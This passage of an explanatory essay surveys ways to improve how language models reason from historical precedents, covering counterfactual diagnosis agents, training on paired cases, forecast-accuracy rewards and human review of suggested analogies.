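If the agent applied its procedure to Vietnam in 1965, it would treat Korea and Dien Bien Phu as rival diagnoses and look for facts that separate them, such as whether the guerrillas were mostly local recruits. A communist enemy would not separate them, since both precedents had one. The agent would then ask what else should be true if Korea were the better guide. Vietnam should have had a massed invasion and a southern government whose people were willing to fight for it. George Ball had pointed out that both were missing.

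The procedure would be harder to trust here than in medicine. No database lists the typical features of a "Korea-type" war, and there are no 853 solved cases to practise on. In a crisis, many facts are unknown rather than absent, so the mistake about the scan would be easy to repeat. The score also gives every matching fact the same weight, so many minor similarities could outweigh one decisive difference. Neustadt and May's lists have the same weakness.

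*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes agents that alter a finding and measure how much the model's confidence in each diagnosis changes. If removing a symptom barely affects its confidence, the symptom gave the diagnosis little support. The method improved average accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting for all seven models tested, by 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 2.2% for a medical model that already did well.

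These were ordinary cases rather than ones designed to mislead the system, and the two physicians who rated its reasoning were among the paper's authors. The method also depends on which details the model treats as important. If a model wrongly treats the country's division as the reason the Korean War was winnable, removing that detail would lower its confidence, and the test would seem to confirm the mistake.

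### Training on pairs of cases

Prompts and agents don't change the model itself. Developers can instead train it on pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail and reward it for answering each correctly.

Poorly chosen pairs can teach an adviser the wrong rule. If developers train it only on bank runs that resemble 2008 but involve an insolvent bank, it could learn to advise against lending whenever a case resembles 2008. It would then pass every trap case but also advise against emergency loans that would save a bank. To prevent this, the training also needs cases where the familiar answer is still right, and cases where surface details change but the answer doesn't.

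In *DiagLoop*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) used both kinds of pair to train an 8-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in building equipment and diseases in patients. For example, a cooling system may fail because a valve is stuck closed or because dirt has built up on the coil. If the valve's sensor still reads "closed" after a command to open, dirt can't be the explanation.

The method starts with written rules about which signs each fault or disease produces. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, picks a cause and invents a case to fit it, and a separate checker rejects cases that break the rules. The small model then has to identify the symptoms, build a causal chain and name the cause. When it fails, the system finds the first wrong step and generates more cases that test that step. The rewards depend on the reasoning as well as the final answer.

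Zhang and colleagues compared their model with the same small model after ordinary training on checked cases. On pairs where the readings changed but the diagnosis didn't, their model got both cases right more often, by 8.7 percentage points for equipment and 7.2 for patients. On cases where the diagnosis had to change, it made the right change more often, by 6.3 and 5.4 points. A model that had only learned to distrust familiar cases would have done worse on the pairs where the diagnosis stayed the same.

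This is the most encouraging training result on surface analogies, but it depends on having written rules. Zhang and colleagues exclude subjects that have only statistical regularities. Bank supervisors could write rules for telling a bank that lacks cash from one that is insolvent, but historians could not do the same for deciding whether a war is like Korea. Even in medicine, the evidence from real patients is limited. On 100 published case reports, experts approved the model's reasoning in 64%, compared with 57% after ordinary training, and the difference could be due to chance.

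Changing a case's answer also doesn't change its causes. The question-answering method *COFFEQA* (2026) creates altered training passages by replacing the original answer with a new one and leaving everything else alone. That can teach a model to rely on the passage instead of memory. In the bank run example, this would mean replacing "the loan was repaid" with "the loan was not repaid" without changing the balance sheet, so the model would learn nothing about why the loan was or wasn't repaid.

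Training on counterfactual examples can also make a model rely too heavily on the prompt, which happened quickly in an artificial task in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). An adviser with this tendency would take every altered detail into account, but would also accept a user's false claim that an election was stolen and look for a matching precedent. Commercial models in the same paper had the opposite problem and performed worst when the prompt contradicted their existing knowledge.

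### Rewarding accurate forecasts

For wars and markets, outcomes are easier to collect than causal rules. A developer can ask a model for a probability, wait to see what happens and reward it for accuracy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, using the following reward:

Reward = −(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

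Such training improves forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two studies by Turtel and colleagues improved this kind of score by 5–10%. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents trained for eight days on questions about events that had not yet happened, and their accuracy generally rose from day to day. Using future events also avoids the memory problem that undermines backtests.

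Researchers are still working out which reward works best in training. When a model has little confidence in its answer, being right or wrong barely changes its score, so the reward does little to encourage exploration on hard questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) got better results on open-ended questions by adding a separate reward for correct answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards forecasts of the same event on several dates, which encourages a model to update well as news arrives.

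None of these rewards depends on the precedent. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that an insolvent bank will repay an emergency loan, because the bank resembles the 2008 lender. A foreign buyer then unexpectedly rescues the bank, which repays the loan. The model receives −0.01, almost the best possible reward. A model that took the insolvency into account and gave 20% receives −0.64. Training would strengthen reliance on the surface analogy.

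Over thousands of forecasts, such luck should average out, because insolvent banks usually don't find a rescuer. But financial crises and wars are rare, so luck has more influence on the questions where people look for historical precedents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

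Long training can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* treats this as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early.

Rewarding right answers may also strengthen familiar methods more than it teaches a model when to abandon them. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that training helped a great deal on problems like those the model had practised, but very little on problems that required a different approach. In one case, accuracy on the unfamiliar problems fell from 70% to 40%. A model that applies a practised method where it no longer works is making much the same mistake as one that fails a trap case, although the study used old models and tested mathematics rather than advice.

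### People as the final check

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* proposes that models supply a wide range of precedents and people choose among them. It recommends showing managers a diagram of what causes what in each case so they can see where the two cases differ.

The study measured how often students misused stories they had read themselves, but it did not test whether they could spot a bad analogy suggested by a model. Even with a hint, the students were no more precise than the best reasoning models.

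People can judge analogies well in the laboratory, but policymakers kept relying on the Korean precedent despite Ball's objections. Reviewers might also trust a model more because it offers a precedent, just as Blair and colleagues' respondents trusted presidents more when they offered one. Reasoning models' wrong analogies are often coherent enough that a reviewer reading quickly would not notice the error.

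The proposal's value depends on how well the reviewer rejects bad suggestions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a manager working alone uses a sound precedent in 20 of 100 decisions, a bad one in 5 and none in the rest. With a model's suggestions, the manager uses a sound precedent in 60 and a bad one in 30. If a bad precedent does as much harm as a sound one does good, the model doubles the net benefit from 15 to 30. If a bad precedent does twice as much harm, the model reduces the net benefit from 10 to zero.

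In a direct test, managers could review the advice that each department needs its own training course. Some would see only the facts of the case, while others would also see the model's analogy with splitting a beam of radiation. If fewer managers in the second group noticed that unhappy staff had been free to quit the trial, the analogy would have made them worse reviewers.

The study also suggests that people and models could look for precedents separately, then compare their choices. This would keep people in practice and stop the model's first suggestion from influencing which precedents they think of. The idea has some indirect support from medicine, where Kim and colleagues found that doctors and DeepSeek-R1 struggled with different questions.

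Reviewers can also ask for several analogies and a comparison of their structure. The study cites research by Gary and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce bias. For models, a longer list may help only a little, since GPT-3.5's parallels hardly improved when it had 15 candidates instead of five. Asking for differences is useful only if the answer includes how each one would change the outcome, which was often missing from the rival memos on Vietnam.

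The evidence for asking for a base rate is better, at least for people, and comes from Lovallo and colleagues' study of private-equity investors. It seems sensible to ask for it first, because a vivid precedent could influence which cases a person or a model counts as comparable. In the bank run, a reviewer would first ask how many banks that took emergency loans repaid them, and then whether this bank is like the lender of 2008.
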